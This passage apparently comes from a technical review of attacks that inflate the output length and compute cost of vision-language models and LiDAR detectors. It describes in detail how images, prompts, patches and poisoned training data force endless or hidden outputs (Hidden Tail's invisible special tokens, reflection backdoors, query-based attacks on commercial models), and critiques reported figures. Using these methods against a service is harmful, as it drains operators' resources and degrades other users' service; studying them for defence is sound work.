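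The direct evidence that small hidden states cause loops is weak. Fu and colleagues took batches of 20 images and replaced more and more of the ordinary ones with images that cause loops. The average hidden-state norm and its variance fell while answer length and repetition rose. This would happen whenever looping answers have smaller hidden states, even if the loop caused the small states.

Removing parts of the attack shows how much each contributes to output length. On Qwen2.5-VL-3B with a cap of 1,024 tokens, the hidden-state loss alone produced an average of 562 tokens. An EOS loss with equal weights produced 844, and weighting it by part of speech raised this to 927. Combining the weighted loss with the hidden-state loss gave 964, and adding momentum gave the full 1,024. Most of the length therefore came from the equally weighted EOS loss, although Fu and colleagues call it only marginally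 effective. Verbose images, which also include an EOS loss, averaged 328 tokens on the same model. Their other two losses, or the balance between the three, may have limited their output length in this set-up.

Literal repetition does not seem essential to the attack either. When Fu and colleagues barred the decoder from repeating any pair of consecutive tokens, the answers induced by LingoLoop still reached the cap, as did those induced by verbose images. Even ordinary answers grew from 68 to 207 tokens, so a rule against repetition can evidently prevent a model from finishing in its usual way.

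The main experiments used 200 images from each collection and covered four models. On MS-COCO, the answers filled at least 98% of the 1,024-token cap for InstructBLIP and Qwen2.5-VL-3B, but 78% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 54% for InternVL3-8B. The abstract's claim that LingoLoop consistently drives models to their limits therefore matches the results for only two of the four models. In the abstract of the ICLR 2026 conference version, Fu and colleagues also report up to 367 times as many tokens as for clean images when they relaxed the cap. If the ordinary answer had about 67 tokens, as on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, that would be roughly 25,000 tokens. Gu and colleagues note that LingoLoop fills whatever cap the operator has set and does not bypass it.

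### RECITE: starting a pattern that sustains itself

Language models tend to continue patterns in the text before them. *Resource Consumption Red-Teaming for Large Vision-Language Models* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses this tendency in an attack called RECITE. The paper is by a different team from the one that created verbose images. The attack takes the model's ordinary answer up to its first punctuation mark and builds a target text from that phrase. One version of the target repeats the last word several times, and another repeats the whole phrase.

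The loss is the cross-entropy between the model's predictions and the target, so it is low when the model gives each target token a high probability. The attack changes the image to minimise this loss until the model starts its answer with the repeated text. The loss contains no term for EOS and covers only the opening of the answer.

After that opening, the text itself keeps the loop going. Gao, Zhang and colleagues found that as the repetition continued, the probability of the most likely token rose and its lead over the second most likely token widened. The model therefore becomes less likely to stop with each repetition, whereas under an attack that only suppresses EOS, the chance of stopping stays roughly the same at every sentence.

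They also tested the repeated text without the image attack, by adding it to the end of the user's question. With three repetitions of the last word, 10% to 88% of the answers ran on without ending, depending on the model, and with ten, 50% to 100% did. This supports the explanation well, because the effect grew with the number of repetitions and needed no altered pixels. Penalising repeated tokens did not reliably break the loop. In one example, as the penalty lowered the score of "flowers", the scores of "flower" and other variants rose.

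The experiments used 50 ImageNet photographs and seven models from the Qwen2.5-VL, LLaVA and InstructBLIP families. The version that repeats a word produced loops of at least 500 tokens for 78 to 100% of the images, while the version that repeats a whole phrase succeeded for 16 to 72%. The average length was close to the cap of 2,048 tokens for nearly every model. For the phrase version, this average must leave out the failures, because the reported average on Qwen2.5-VL-7B was exactly 2,048 tokens even though the attack succeeded for only 44% of the images.

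The abstract reports a 26-fold increase in latency and an additional 20% in GPU utilisation and memory consumption. These figures do not match the detailed results. Latency rose 31-fold on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, 55-fold on the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA and 6-fold on InstructBLIP. The factor of 26 is close to the average increase in output length. GPU utilisation, the share of time that the GPU is busy, rose by 3 to 10 percentage points, and memory use by 0.4 to 10 points. The largest rise in utilisation, from 47.5% to 57.5%, is a relative increase of 21% and may be the source of the 20% figure, but no memory result comes close to 20%. Gao, Zhang and colleagues do not report energy use in joules.

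The small factor for InstructBLIP probably reflects something unusual in the set-up. An ordinary answer of 39 tokens took 191 seconds, and about 2,000 extra tokens added 964 seconds, or just under half a second each. At that rate, about 170 of the 191 seconds did not depend on the length of the answer. Fu and colleagues got a longer ordinary answer from the same model in under five seconds.

### Making length itself the objective

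The number of tokens in an answer has no useful gradient, but reinforcement learning needs only a score for each attempt. In their verbose-text induction attack, Luo and colleagues train a small language model, GPT-2 XL, to write prompts and reward it according to the length of the victim model's finished answer. The reward therefore reflects everything that happens after the first token.

During this search, the victim receives no image. Luo and colleagues put the vectors of the malicious prompt where the image vectors would normally go. Once they have a prompt that produces very long answers, they perturb a real photograph so that its vectors resemble those of the prompt. They minimise

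L = −S + αD

where S is the average cosine similarity between each image vector and the prompt vector it should imitate, D is the standard deviation of those similarities, and α sets the balance. The term D discourages the search from matching a few vectors well and neglecting the others. It helped most on BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP, which represent a picture with only 32 vectors. LLaVA uses 576, so a few poor matches matter less.

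The prompt is therefore optimized for output length, while the image is optimized only to resemble the prompt. The second stage needs less computation because it does not have to run the language component at every step, but some of the effect can be lost between the stages. Luo and colleagues found that very short prompts kept their effect best. On InstructBLIP, a two-token prompt repeated to fill all 32 positions led to answers of 1,014 tokens, compared with 883 for a 32-position prompt without repetition. They suggest that repetition suits images because neighbouring pixels are also largely redundant.

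The match can be loose. In an example from LLaVA, the cosine similarities rose from around zero but stayed below 0.2, where a perfect match would score one. That is far higher than vectors with thousands of components would usually reach by chance, but the altered picture is not just the prompt in another form.

With 100 MS-COCO photographs and a cap of 1,024 tokens, the answers averaged 1,014 tokens on InstructBLIP and exactly 1,024 on BLIP-2, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL. The reported factors of 122 for BLIP-2 and 6.5 for Qwen2-VL come from dividing the same 1,024 tokens by ordinary answers of 8.4 and 158 tokens, so they don't show which model was easier to attack. Gu and colleagues state in their survey that this attack produces more than 10,000 output tokens for a single query, which the cap rules out. The number may come from the paper's title. Luo and colleagues plotted inference time against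 answer length but did not report latency or energy for the attacked images.

### Hidden Tail: a normal answer with an invisible ending

The attacker in the experiments above chooses both the picture and the question, and does not mind if the answer is nonsense. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden Tail*, consider an attacker who posts altered pictures online and waits for other people's software to pick them up. These pictures have to work with questions the attacker cannot foresee, and the answers should not make the person reading them suspicious.

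Hidden Tail makes a model answer the question properly and then write one special token over and over. Special tokens are markers in the model's vocabulary that structure its input and output, for example by showing where a speaker's turn begins. Each repeated token takes a decoding step, but the user doesn't see it because chat software normally removes special tokens before displaying an answer.

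Three losses produce this structure. A cross-entropy loss pushes the model to reproduce its ordinary answer, another pushes it to output the special token at each of the next 1,024 positions, and a third lowers the score of EOS throughout. During the search, Zhang and colleagues give more weight to whichever loss is improving most slowly.

To make the picture work with varied questions, they had GPT-4o write 60 questions about each image. They used 40 in the search, picking one at random at each step, and kept 20 for testing. The sample was only ten photographs for each of three models.

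With output capped at 2,048 tokens, the attack reached the cap in 72% of tests on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 84% on MiMo-VL and 68% on Gemma 3. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the total length rose from 80 to 1,543 tokens, of which the user would see 160. GPT-4.1-mini, acting as judge, rated the visible answers 4.75 out of 5, compared with 4.72 for ordinary ones. On the other two models, the ratings fell from 4.67 to 4.29 and from 4.09 to 3.68.

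The factor of 19 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B may be too high. When the team optimised an image only to reproduce the ordinary answers, with no hidden tail, the model still produced 168 tokens, about twice the clean figure of 80. This suggests that the clean answers are not quite the right baseline. Compared with 168 tokens, the attack multiplied the length by about nine.

All three losses were necessary. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, suppressing EOS alone produced only 207 tokens, probably in part because one picture had to work with many questions. Without the loss that preserves the ordinary answer, the output still totaled 1,555 tokens, but the visible part shrank to 53 tokens and its rating fell to 1.84. Without the loss for the special token, the answers averaged 845 tokens, nearly all of which the user would have seen.

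Even the repetition of the special token does not continue indefinitely. When Zhang and colleagues raised the cap to 4,096 tokens, the share of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answers that reached the cap fell from 72% to 52%, although the average total still rose to 2,365 tokens.

### Changing the picture and the question together

Ni and colleagues assume an attacker who uses the service directly and controls both the image and the prompt. Their joint pixel-prompt optimisation alternates between changing the pixels by gradient descent and building the prompt, which can grow to 200 words. It builds the prompt from words about appearance, position and meaning, and from phrases in the model's earlier answers that add something new. It measures the energy used after each change and, at the end, keeps the image and prompt that used the most.

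The pixel search again lowers the probability of EOS, but only on the text the model processes before it starts to answer. A second loss makes the image vectors less similar to the prompt vectors. A third penalises the error and variance left when a fixed random projection compresses the hidden states. Ni and colleagues present this third loss as useful in practice and do not claim it explains the longer answers.

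Optimising both inputs increased energy use more than optimising either alone. The table gives energy use on MS-COCO as a multiple of that for the clean input.

| Model | Image only | Prompt only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 11.0× | 20.2× | 34.5× |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 3.9× | 3.4× | 5.8× |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 3.0× | 3.2× | 4.1× |
| InstructBLIP | 2.4× | 3.1× | 5.6× |
| MiniGPT-4 | 4.3× | 4.3× | 6.8× |

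For most of these models, the prompt alone did at least as well as the image alone. A longer prompt is not enough by itself, because a neutral 200-word request for a fuller description raised energy by a factor of at most 2.04. But an attacker who can write the prompt could also ask for a very long essay, which no control in the main comparison tests. Such a request might fill much of the cap without altering the image, so the practical advantage of the joint attack remains uncertain.

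Between 0% and 1.9% of the answers contained loops, depending on the model and dataset. Ni and colleagues counted an answer as looping if a block of at least 16 tokens occurred three times or a block of at least 32 occurred twice. Only 5.6% of the final runs reached the 512-token cap, so the attack mostly produces long answers that end on their own.

### The reported figures side by side

The table shows two models for each attack. Lengths are in tokens, except those from Ni and colleagues, who counted words in their main experiments. The results are for MS-COCO, except those for RECITE, which used ImageNet. For RECITE, the table gives the lengths from the repeated-word version. An arrow separates the figure for ordinary inputs from the figure under attack.

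| Attack and model | Cap (tokens) | Normal length | Attacked length | Verbose images, same test | Latency (s) | Energy (J) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LingoLoop, InstructBLIP | 1,024 | 86 | 1,002 | 332 | 4.9 → 57.3 | 429 → 3,152 |
| LingoLoop, Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 1,024 | 67 | 1,020 | 395 | 2.2 → 32.9 | 430 → 7,091 |
| RECITE, InstructBLIP | 2,048 | 39 | 2,030 | Not tested | 191 → 1,155 | Not reported |
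| RECITE, Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 2,048 | 63 | 2,023 | Not tested | 2.8 → 87.6 | Not reported |
| Verbose-text induction, InstructBLIP | 1,024 | 12 | 1,014 | 1,004 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Verbose-text induction, Qwen2-VL-2B | 1,024 | 158 | 1,024 | 809 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Hidden Tail, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 2,048 | 80 | 1,543 (160 visible) | 475 | 2.7 → 49.4 | Not reported |
| Hidden Tail, MiMo-VL-7B | 2,048 | 324 | 1,831 (468 visible) | 1,224 | 12.9 → 73.2 | Not reported |
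| Joint optimisation, InstructBLIP | 512 | 50 words | 251 words | 130 words | 3.7 → 17.6 | 618 → 3,476 |
| Joint optimisation, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 512 | 80 words | 441 words | 252 words | 4.6 → 24.0 | 946 → 5,459 |

Amplification factors from different papers should not be ranked against each other, because they depend on the length of the model's ordinary answers. LingoLoop and verbose-text induction both produced about 1,000 tokens from InstructBLIP under the same cap. The factor is 12 in one study, where ordinary answers averaged 86 tokens, and 87 in the other, where they averaged 12 tokens. Different prompts are a likely reason for the difference in answer length. Latency and energy figures are also hard to compare because they come from different graphics cards.

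The measured strength of verbose images, the usual baseline, also varies widely between papers. Against InstructBLIP, Fu and colleagues ran the method for 300 search steps and obtained 332 tokens, while Luo and colleagues ran it for 5,000 steps and obtained 1,004. The prompts and some other settings differed too, so the steps may not explain the whole gap. Still, LingoLoop's threefold lead on this model may mean only that it finds a long answer in fewer steps than verbose images need. Verbose-text induction leads by only 1% on InstructBLIP, and the cap on output length makes it impossible to know whether either attack would have produced longer answers.

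Hidden Tail was allowed to change the image much more than the other attacks. LingoLoop, verbose-text induction and the joint attack keep to the limit used for verbose images, a change of 8 in each colour value. Zhang and colleagues allowed Hidden Tail a change of 64, but applied it after the model's preprocessing had rescaled the colours, so the two limits are not directly comparable. When they tested a limit of 8 on the preprocessed values, Hidden Tail's responses almost never reached the output cap, and the total length on Qwen2.5-VL-7B was 164 tokens. Ni and colleagues also found its effect comparatively weak under their stricter pixel limit. Zhang and colleagues' verbose-images baseline is not quite the original method, because they adapted it to many questions and used their own weighting scheme.

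The decoding method also affects output length. The joint attack's main results come from random sampling, which gives the EOS token more chances to be selected, while the experiments on LingoLoop, verbose-text induction and Hidden Tail mostly used greedy search. Random sampling reduced Hidden Tail's total output on Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 1,543 to 1,076 tokens.

In the fairest comparison, Ni and colleagues ran their joint attack and LingoLoop on the same images, with greedy search and a 512-token cap. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, both nearly reached the cap, with 511 tokens for the joint attack and 502 for LingoLoop. On InstructBLIP, LingoLoop produced much longer outputs, 495 tokens to 393, although it altered only the image.

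### Longer answers and the risk of notice

As with verbose images, an attacker who wants longer answers usually has to change the picture more visibly. When Luo and colleagues limited the change in each colour value to 2, the answers averaged 380 tokens and the LPIPS score for visible difference was 0.011. A limit of 8 gave 1,014 tokens and a score of 0.114. Gao, Zhang and colleagues showed 40 people RECITE's images alongside versions altered by random noise or compression, and asked which looked most like an attack. The participants chose RECITE's only 6.88% of the time. That result depends on how strong the noise and compression were, and it covers only the picture, whereas a user would notice a word repeated two thousand times.

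Software can also easily recognise a loop, so long answers that do not repeat themselves may go unnoticed for longer. When Ni and colleagues had GPT-5.5 score the answers, those to the joint attack got 3.32 for redundancy and 3.59 for relevance. Both scores fall between those for verbose images and those for ordinary answers. The joint attack's answers are noticeably worse than ordinary ones, but they still describe the picture to some extent.

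Hidden Tail comes closest to combining a very long output with a normal answer, but it needs the larger perturbation and does not hide the delay. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the average response took 49 seconds instead of 3. Zhang and colleagues expect users to blame the network. If the service displays text as the model writes it, users might not notice the delay at all, because they could read the visible answer while the model was still producing the tail. The operator can still count the tokens in the tail, because its own software generates them.

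## What access an attacker needs to a multimodal model

Most of the attacks described so far require the victim model's weights, which companies that sell model access usually keep secret. An attacker without the weights can craft images using a similar public model, learn from the victim's replies to queries, or tamper with its training data. Each of these methods has worked to some extent, but they usually lengthen the victim's answers much less than attacks that use its weights.

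### Crafting the input on a different model

Gao and colleagues tested transfer by giving each model the verbose images or videos they had made for the others. The table shows the average answer length in tokens, on MS-COCO for the image models and MSVD for the video models. Each range covers the results across the different models used to craft the inputs.

| Target model | Ordinary input | Crafted on another model | Crafted on the target |
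|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 9 | 36–141 | 227 |
| InstructBLIP | 64 | 92–109 | 140 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 45 | 229–297 | 321 |
| VideoChat-2 | 14 | 63–73 | 166 |
| Video-Vicuna | 77 | 91–102 | 263 |
| Video-LLaMA | 60 | 85–103 | 180 |

Transferred inputs lengthened the answers of all six models. On MiniGPT-4, they added 67 to 91% as many tokens as images made for that model did, but on Video-Vicuna they added only 7 to 14% as many.

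The choice of source model also mattered. BLIP-2 generated about 140 tokens for images made on InstructBLIP or MiniGPT-4, but only 36 for images made on BLIP. This is probably because InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4 reuse BLIP-2's image encoder, so a perturbation that distorts the encoder's output in one model should distort it in the others. An attacker who knows which public components a service uses may therefore do better than one who has to guess.

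The table omits BLIP because two of its three transfer results look wrong. With images crafted against MiniGPT-4, BLIP supposedly took 10.23 seconds to write 48.5 tokens, although in another test it wrote 66 tokens in 1.1 seconds. The slower result closely matches MiniGPT-4's ordinary answers, which averaged 45 tokens and 10.39 seconds. The result for images crafted against InstructBLIP has the same problem. The third result is plausible but weak, since images crafted against BLIP-2 raised BLIP's average only from 10 to 14.5 tokens.

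*VLMInferSlow* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) found almost no transfer. Across seven models, verbose images crafted on other models changed the average answer length by between −7% and +18%. MiniGPT-4's answers to MS-COCO photographs grew by 4%, whereas Gao and colleagues had found at least a fivefold increase. The images were probably too weak. Wang and colleagues ran the search for 50 steps instead of 1,000, and even the images they made for BLIP lengthened its answers by only 125%, compared with about 3,100% in the earlier work.

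### Estimating a gradient from queries

The attack that Wang and colleagues propose queries the victim directly and estimates the gradient from its replies. At each step, it generates a random noise pattern and sends two versions of the image, one with a little of the pattern added and one with the same amount subtracted. If the first version scores higher on the attacker's objective, adding more of the pattern will probably help. If it scores lower, subtracting the pattern will probably help. The size of the difference indicates by how much. The attack repeats this with q patterns and averages the results:

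g = (1 / 2ηq) Σ [L(δ + ημⱼ) − L(δ − ημⱼ)] μⱼ

Here δ is the current perturbation, μⱼ is the j-th noise pattern, η is the size of the trial change, and L is the objective. The sum runs over the q patterns, and g is the estimated gradient.

Each estimate is very rough because the attack tries only five patterns per step, while a picture of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 colour values. The attack therefore needs many steps to make progress. Five patterns require ten queries, so the 500 steps in the experiments take 5,000 queries per image.

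Because this method never differentiates the objective, the objective can include the number of tokens directly. It also has two terms similar to the losses for verbose images. One lowers the probability of the EOS token, mainly near the end of the answer, and the other makes the hundred most likely tokens at each position more equally likely. To compute these two terms, an attacker needs token probabilities, or the scores behind them, along with the text. Wang and colleagues say that most commercial providers return them, but an interface may return only text, or probabilities for just a few tokens. Their ablation suggests that the attack would be weaker with text alone. On one model, the full objective lengthened answers by 128%, while the length term, which needs only the text, lengthened them by 64%.

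The 128% increase, the largest in the study's main experiments, came from a version of Flamingo whose language model has only 125 million parameters. Response time on the same test rose by 106%. The largest increase in response time, 115%, came from GIT, another small model. On MS-COCO, the other six models' answers grew by 47 to 79%. Simply disturbing the picture may account for part of these smaller increases, since ordinary JPEG compression lengthened BLIP's answers by 29%. The perturbations were about as faint as in the white-box work. On Flamingo, they changed colour values by a root mean square of about 7 out of 255.

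An increase of 128% is a factor of 2.3, near the bottom of the range of 2.2 to 31.8 for verbose images with white-box access. The results for BLIP are easier to compare directly because both studies used the version with 224 million parameters. Its answers became 1.7 times as long with estimated gradients and 31.8 times as long with exact ones, although the two studies used different decoding methods.

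Wang and colleagues describe their query attack's results as comparable to those of white-box attacks. In their tests, verbose images, a white-box attack, lengthened answers by 122% on Flamingo, 125% on BLIP, 100% on GIT and 20% on Florence. The query attack did better on Flamingo and Florence. But it ran for 500 steps with estimated gradients, while verbose images had 50 steps with exact ones, so the comparison reveals little about what a white-box attacker could achieve with more steps.

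### Using only the finished answer

ChronoPatch, the attack by Xing and colleagues, needs access only to the model's finished answers. It starts with random coloured patches covering up to 5% of the picture and measures the length of the answer each one produces. A genetic search like the one used for sponge examples then improves the patches. Once a patch produces a long enough answer, the attack makes the patch fainter, checking after each change that the answer is still long.

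On MS-COCO, ChronoPatch, which alters 5% of the picture, lengthened answers by 45% on LLaVA-1.5, 133% on Qwen3-VL-8B and 320% on InternVL3-8B. Answers from InternVL3-8B averaged 1,022 tokens, almost exactly the output cap. When Xing and colleagues confined a gradient-estimating attack to the same 5%, it lengthened the three models' answers by only 21 to 32%. Much of the extra text from ChronoPatch was repetition. On InternVL3-8B, the share of four-token sequences that repeated earlier ones rose from 8% to 66%.

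Larger models required more queries. To find a patch that drove the answer to the length cap, the search needed an average of 312 queries on the 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL and 1,093 on the 32-billion-parameter version. The share of images on which it succeeded within 500 queries fell from 92% to 36%. LLaVA-1.5 was much harder to attack. After 20,000 queries, the search had achieved about 92% of its eventual gain in length. Making the patch fainter can take thousands more queries.

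Xing and colleagues also tested crafted images on three commercial multimodal models, with at most 500 queries to each service. None of the other attacks covered here has been tried on a commercial model. (The Azure test with sponge examples involved a text translation service.)

| Commercial model | Answer length | Response time |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 1.82× | 2.25× |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 1.42× | 1.82× |
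| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.38× | 2.29× |

The longer answers alone do not easily explain the longer response times. For all three models, response time grew by a larger factor than answer length, which could not happen if each response took a fixed time plus a constant time per token. Changes in server load could be responsible, as could hidden reasoning that the token counts left out. Xing and colleagues sent normal and attacked requests in random order, which should even out the load over many requests, but they do not say how many images they tested. They also report no results for random patches on these services. The answer lengths, none of which doubled, are therefore better evidence than the times.

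### One patch for many videos

Searching for a new perturbation for each clip is impractical on live video, because the scene will have passed before the search finishes. *VidDoS* instead prepares a universal perturbation, a single patch that replaces the pixels in the same corner of every frame. The attacker needs the victim model's weights and a collection of suitable videos to train the patch, but no further gradients or queries to use it. Hidden Tail's images also work with many questions, but the attacker has to repeat the search for each new photograph.

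In the tests, the models mostly answered closed questions, such as whether a driver needs to take over, whose normal answer is often one word. The training therefore pushes the model towards a long, repetitive text and penalises an early EOS token and an opening "Yes" or "No". In the ablation test on Qwen3-VL-4B, the full method produced 173 tokens. It produced 135 without the penalty on short openings, and only 58 with just the loss for the repetitive text.

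The patch works partly because it withstands the frame sampling and averaging that weaken a single verbose image in a video. If a perturbation shifts a feature by d in one of eight frames, averaging reduces the shift to d/8, and if the model skips that frame, the shift disappears. If the same patch shifts the feature by d in every frame, the average shift is still d. Combining neighbouring regions within a frame also weakens faint noise, because the small changes to each region can cancel out. A patch is less affected because it completely overwrites the regions it covers.

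The experiments give clearer evidence that a perturbation's strength matters than that its concentration does. With faint added noise instead of a replacement patch, Qwen3-VL-4B still gave its normal two-token answer. A replacement patch at random positions produced 104 tokens, so the fixed corner helped but was not essential. Faint noise can still work after frame sampling and pooling if the attacker optimises it for one clip, as verbose videos did on VideoChat-2, but finding one faint pattern that works on every clip may be much harder. A patch that replaces pixels has the disadvantage of being visible to people.

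The abstract of *VidDoS* reports a more than 205-fold increase in tokens and a more than 15-fold increase in latency, but these figures come from different models. The token figure is for Video-LLaVA, whose answers grew from 2 to 411 tokens while its response time rose 30-fold, from 0.38 to 11.47 seconds. The latency figure seems to be Qwen3-VL-4B's increase in seconds, misread as a ratio. That model's response time rose by 15.4 seconds, from 0.16 to 15.57, which is a 97-fold increase.

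Latency still grew by a much smaller factor than length, because writing the two-token answer was a small part of Video-LLaVA's normal response time. Each extra token took about 27 milliseconds, so writing that answer took about 0.05 of the 0.38 seconds. Nearly all the rest was fixed time for processing the video and the question.

The averages also varied a lot between tests. For Qwen3-VL-4B on the same collection of driving videos, the paper reports average output lengths under attack of 173, 395 and 487 tokens in different experiments. All the averages are multiples of 0.05, which suggests that each test used only about 20 videos.

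A patch trained on one collection of driving videos worked well on another, making LLaVA-NeXT-Video write 487 tokens. On general videos, the model wrote only 63 tokens with the patch, fewer than the 89 it wrote for unaltered videos in the main test. The patch is therefore universal only among videos similar to those used to train it. The paper does not test whether a patch trained on one model works on another.

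### Planting a trigger in the training data

An attacker who can alter a model's training data doesn't need access to its weights or replies. Gu and colleagues treat this as a different way to deliver an attack on the same bottleneck, since the model still spends the extra time generating tokens. The attacker usually plants a backdoor, so the model learns to behave normally unless a particular trigger appears in the input.

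Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Reflection Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Model for Autonomous Driving*, used faint reflections as the trigger. Windscreens often reflect nearby objects, so these images look unremarkable. They took DriveLM, a dataset of driving scenes with questions and answers, and blended a reflection of a person, vehicle or bird into the front-camera view in 10% of the training samples. They added a long, irrelevant passage to the start of the corresponding answers, which was a funny story in one version and a notice that the model needed updating in the other. They trained Qwen2-VL (2 billion parameters) and LLaMA-Adapter (7 billion) on the altered data.

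The backdoor was unreliable. Between 0% and 46% of answers to images with the trigger began with the added passage, depending on the model, the reflected object and the passage. Qwen2-VL almost never produced the funny story when the image contained the reflection of a person, bus or bird, but it produced the update notice in 19% to 43% of answers for the same three objects.

The average increase in length was also modest. In one test on LLaMA-Adapter, the average answer grew 29%, from 177 to 229 words. Only 28% of the answers contained the added passage. If the others were unchanged, the affected answers grew by an average of about 186 words, roughly doubling in length.

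Extra text can do more harm at the start of an answer than the same amount at the end, because a program that reads the answer as it arrives has to wait for that text to finish before it can act. The backdoor causes this delay by putting a story first, whereas Hidden Tail puts its extra tokens at the end, so the program can act before they appear.

### What the attacker spends and what the victim loses

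In the white-box attack on BLIP-2, the attacker has to use an attack image about 220 times before the extra energy the victim uses exceeds the energy used to make the image. In a query attack, most of the computation for the search runs on the victim's hardware, and the attacker pays whatever the service charges for the requests.

The attack by Wang and colleagues uses 5,000 queries to make one image, which generate roughly as much text as 5,000 ordinary answers, or more as the answers grow. The finished image increases output by 128%, so each use adds the equivalent of 1.28 ordinary answers, and the attacker would have to use it about 3,900 times to cause more extra output than the search did. ChronoPatch needs an average of 794 queries to find an effective patch on Qwen3-VL-8B, which implies about 600 uses, not counting the queries needed to make the patch fainter. An attacker who only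 wants to load the service could skip the search and send ordinary requests.

Attackers who send the finished image themselves may also have to pay for the longer answers, since many services charge by the token. The attack makes more economic sense when other people's software submits the image, as Hidden Tail assumes. The attacker then pays only for the search, once, and other users or the operator pay for every long answer. But the attacker does not control those requests, and Xing and colleagues expect their images to be reusable only when the target's conditions match those of the search.

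An attacker can run the white-box search for a universal patch once and reuse the patch on every similar video. Each affected request can then take many seconds longer, as on Qwen3-VL-4B. The backdoor takes the attacker even less computation because the victim does the training, but it is hard to get altered images and answers into a tenth of the training data.

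## Where the running time of a LiDAR detector depends on its input

An attacker can lengthen a LiDAR detector's running time only by increasing the number of points, grid cells or candidate boxes it processes. This works only where the designers have not fixed that number in advance. Unlike a language model, the detector has no end-of-sequence (EOS) token that an attacker could delay.

### From points to scored boxes

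Some LiDAR detectors divide the space into small cubes, record whether each cube contains a point from the sweep, and treat the result as an image of the scene from above, known as a bird's-eye view. Others group the points in each grid cell, or voxel, and compute a feature vector from them. The widely used detector PointPillars has cells, called pillars, that span the full height of the scene.

Sorting takes time in proportion to the number of points. *SlowLiDAR* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2023), which introduced attacks on the speed of LiDAR detectors, concluded that an attacker would have to add a great many points to slow this stage noticeably. Voxel-based designs also generally limit the number of points per voxel and keep a random sample if there are more, so adding extra points to one voxel gains the attacker little.

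A neural network called the backbone then processes the grid with convolutions, filters that combine each cell with its neighbours. The detection heads turn the result into candidate boxes, which NMS then filters. In *VALO*, Soyyigit, Yao and Yun (2024) timed each stage of two detectors on a Jetson AGX Xavier, a small computer for robots and vehicles. The table gives the shortest and 99th-percentile times in milliseconds.

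| Stage | PointPillars | CenterPoint |
|---|---|---|
| Loading the points | 8.0–11.0 | 8.2–11.3 |
| Computing cell features | 5.8–6.4 | 3.6–3.9 |
| 3D backbone | 5.8–7.8 | 53.6–134.3 |
| Projecting onto the bird's-eye view | 3.1–4.7 | 4.2–5.6 |
| 2D backbone | 53.5–54.2 | 71.0–71.5 |
| Detection heads | 56.9–64.5 | 100.9–106.6 |
| Whole detector | 136.8–146.1 | 245.8–329.0 |

The average stage times add up to almost exactly the average total, so the time for the detection heads must include removing duplicates. On ordinary scenes, that step evidently varies by only a few milliseconds. Nearly all the variation in CenterPoint's running time comes from its 3D backbone.

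Newer hardware and software are much faster. *PRISA* (2026) reports that PointPillars and an object tracker together take 21 milliseconds per sweep on a Jetson AGX Thor, with 20 to 30 objects in the scene. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) reports 34 milliseconds for PointPillars and 80 for CenterPoint on an RTX 3090, a desktop graphics card, without specially optimised software. These are typical times and don't show how much the running time varies between sweeps.

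### How NMS processes the boxes

NMS starts with N candidate boxes and their scores. In the version that Liu and colleagues analysed, it has four steps:

1. Discard every box whose confidence score is below a threshold. This takes N checks.
2. Sort the remaining boxes by score. In the worst case, the work grows as N log N, slightly faster than the number of boxes.
3. Keep only the K boxes with the highest scores.
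4. Move the highest-scoring box to the output, measure how much every remaining box overlaps it, and discard those that overlap it too much. Repeat until no boxes remain.

The usual measure of overlap is the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover.

The cost of the fourth step depends on how the boxes lie. Suppose 1,000 boxes enter it and all of them cover the same car. The first round compares the best box with the other 999, discards them all, and the loop ends after 999 comparisons. If instead the 1,000 boxes lie apart from one another, no round discards anything. The first round takes 999 comparisons, the second 998, and so on:

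999 + 998 + … + 1 = 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500

The same number of boxes therefore needs 500 times as many comparisons. A more ordinary scene might have ten cars with 100 boxes on each, which takes 5,490 comparisons. To slow NMS, an attacker has to get more boxes past the confidence threshold and keep them apart. SlowLiDAR's objective has a term for each of these goals.

The limit K is an admission cap: it limits how many boxes enter the overlap loop. With K set to 300, the loop needs at most 44,850 comparisons, however many boxes the network proposes. An emission cap limits the number of boxes in the final output, and it saves work only if the software stops the loop once the output is full.

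The number of comparisons only roughly indicates the running time. Gu and colleagues note that running time also depends on whether the software treats each class of object separately and on how well it uses the hardware. Many GPU versions of NMS compute the overlap of every pair of boxes in parallel before they discard any. They make 499,500 comparisons for 1,000 boxes even if all the boxes overlap, so spacing matters much less, but the GPU can make these comparisons quickly. NMS written as a Python loop is much slower, and Liu and colleagues found that detectors with such a loop were generally more vulnerable than those with NMS written in C++.

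### Whether the network's own cost is fixed

Liu and colleagues focused on NMS because they considered the backbone's input size and number of computations generally fixed. This is true of dense convolutions, which process every cell of the grid, including the empty ones. The running time of the 2D backbones in the table varied by about 1%.

Most of a 3D grid is empty air, so processing every cell wastes computation. In *VoxelNet* (2017), an early detector, dense 3D convolutions took 170 of the 225 milliseconds of running time. Later detectors such as SECOND and CenterPoint use sparse convolutions, which store and process only the occupied voxels. *MURAL* (Soyyigit, Yao and Yun, 2025) shows a street scene in which only 12,342 of 360,000 pillars (3.4%) contain any points.

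How much sparse convolution saves depends on the scene. *Efficient and Robust LiDAR-Based End-to-End Navigation* (2021) describes its computation and memory access as growing linearly with the number of input points. In that paper, moving data took most of the time, so halving the number of channels (the values stored for each voxel) made one network only 1.1 times faster, although it cut the arithmetic to a quarter.

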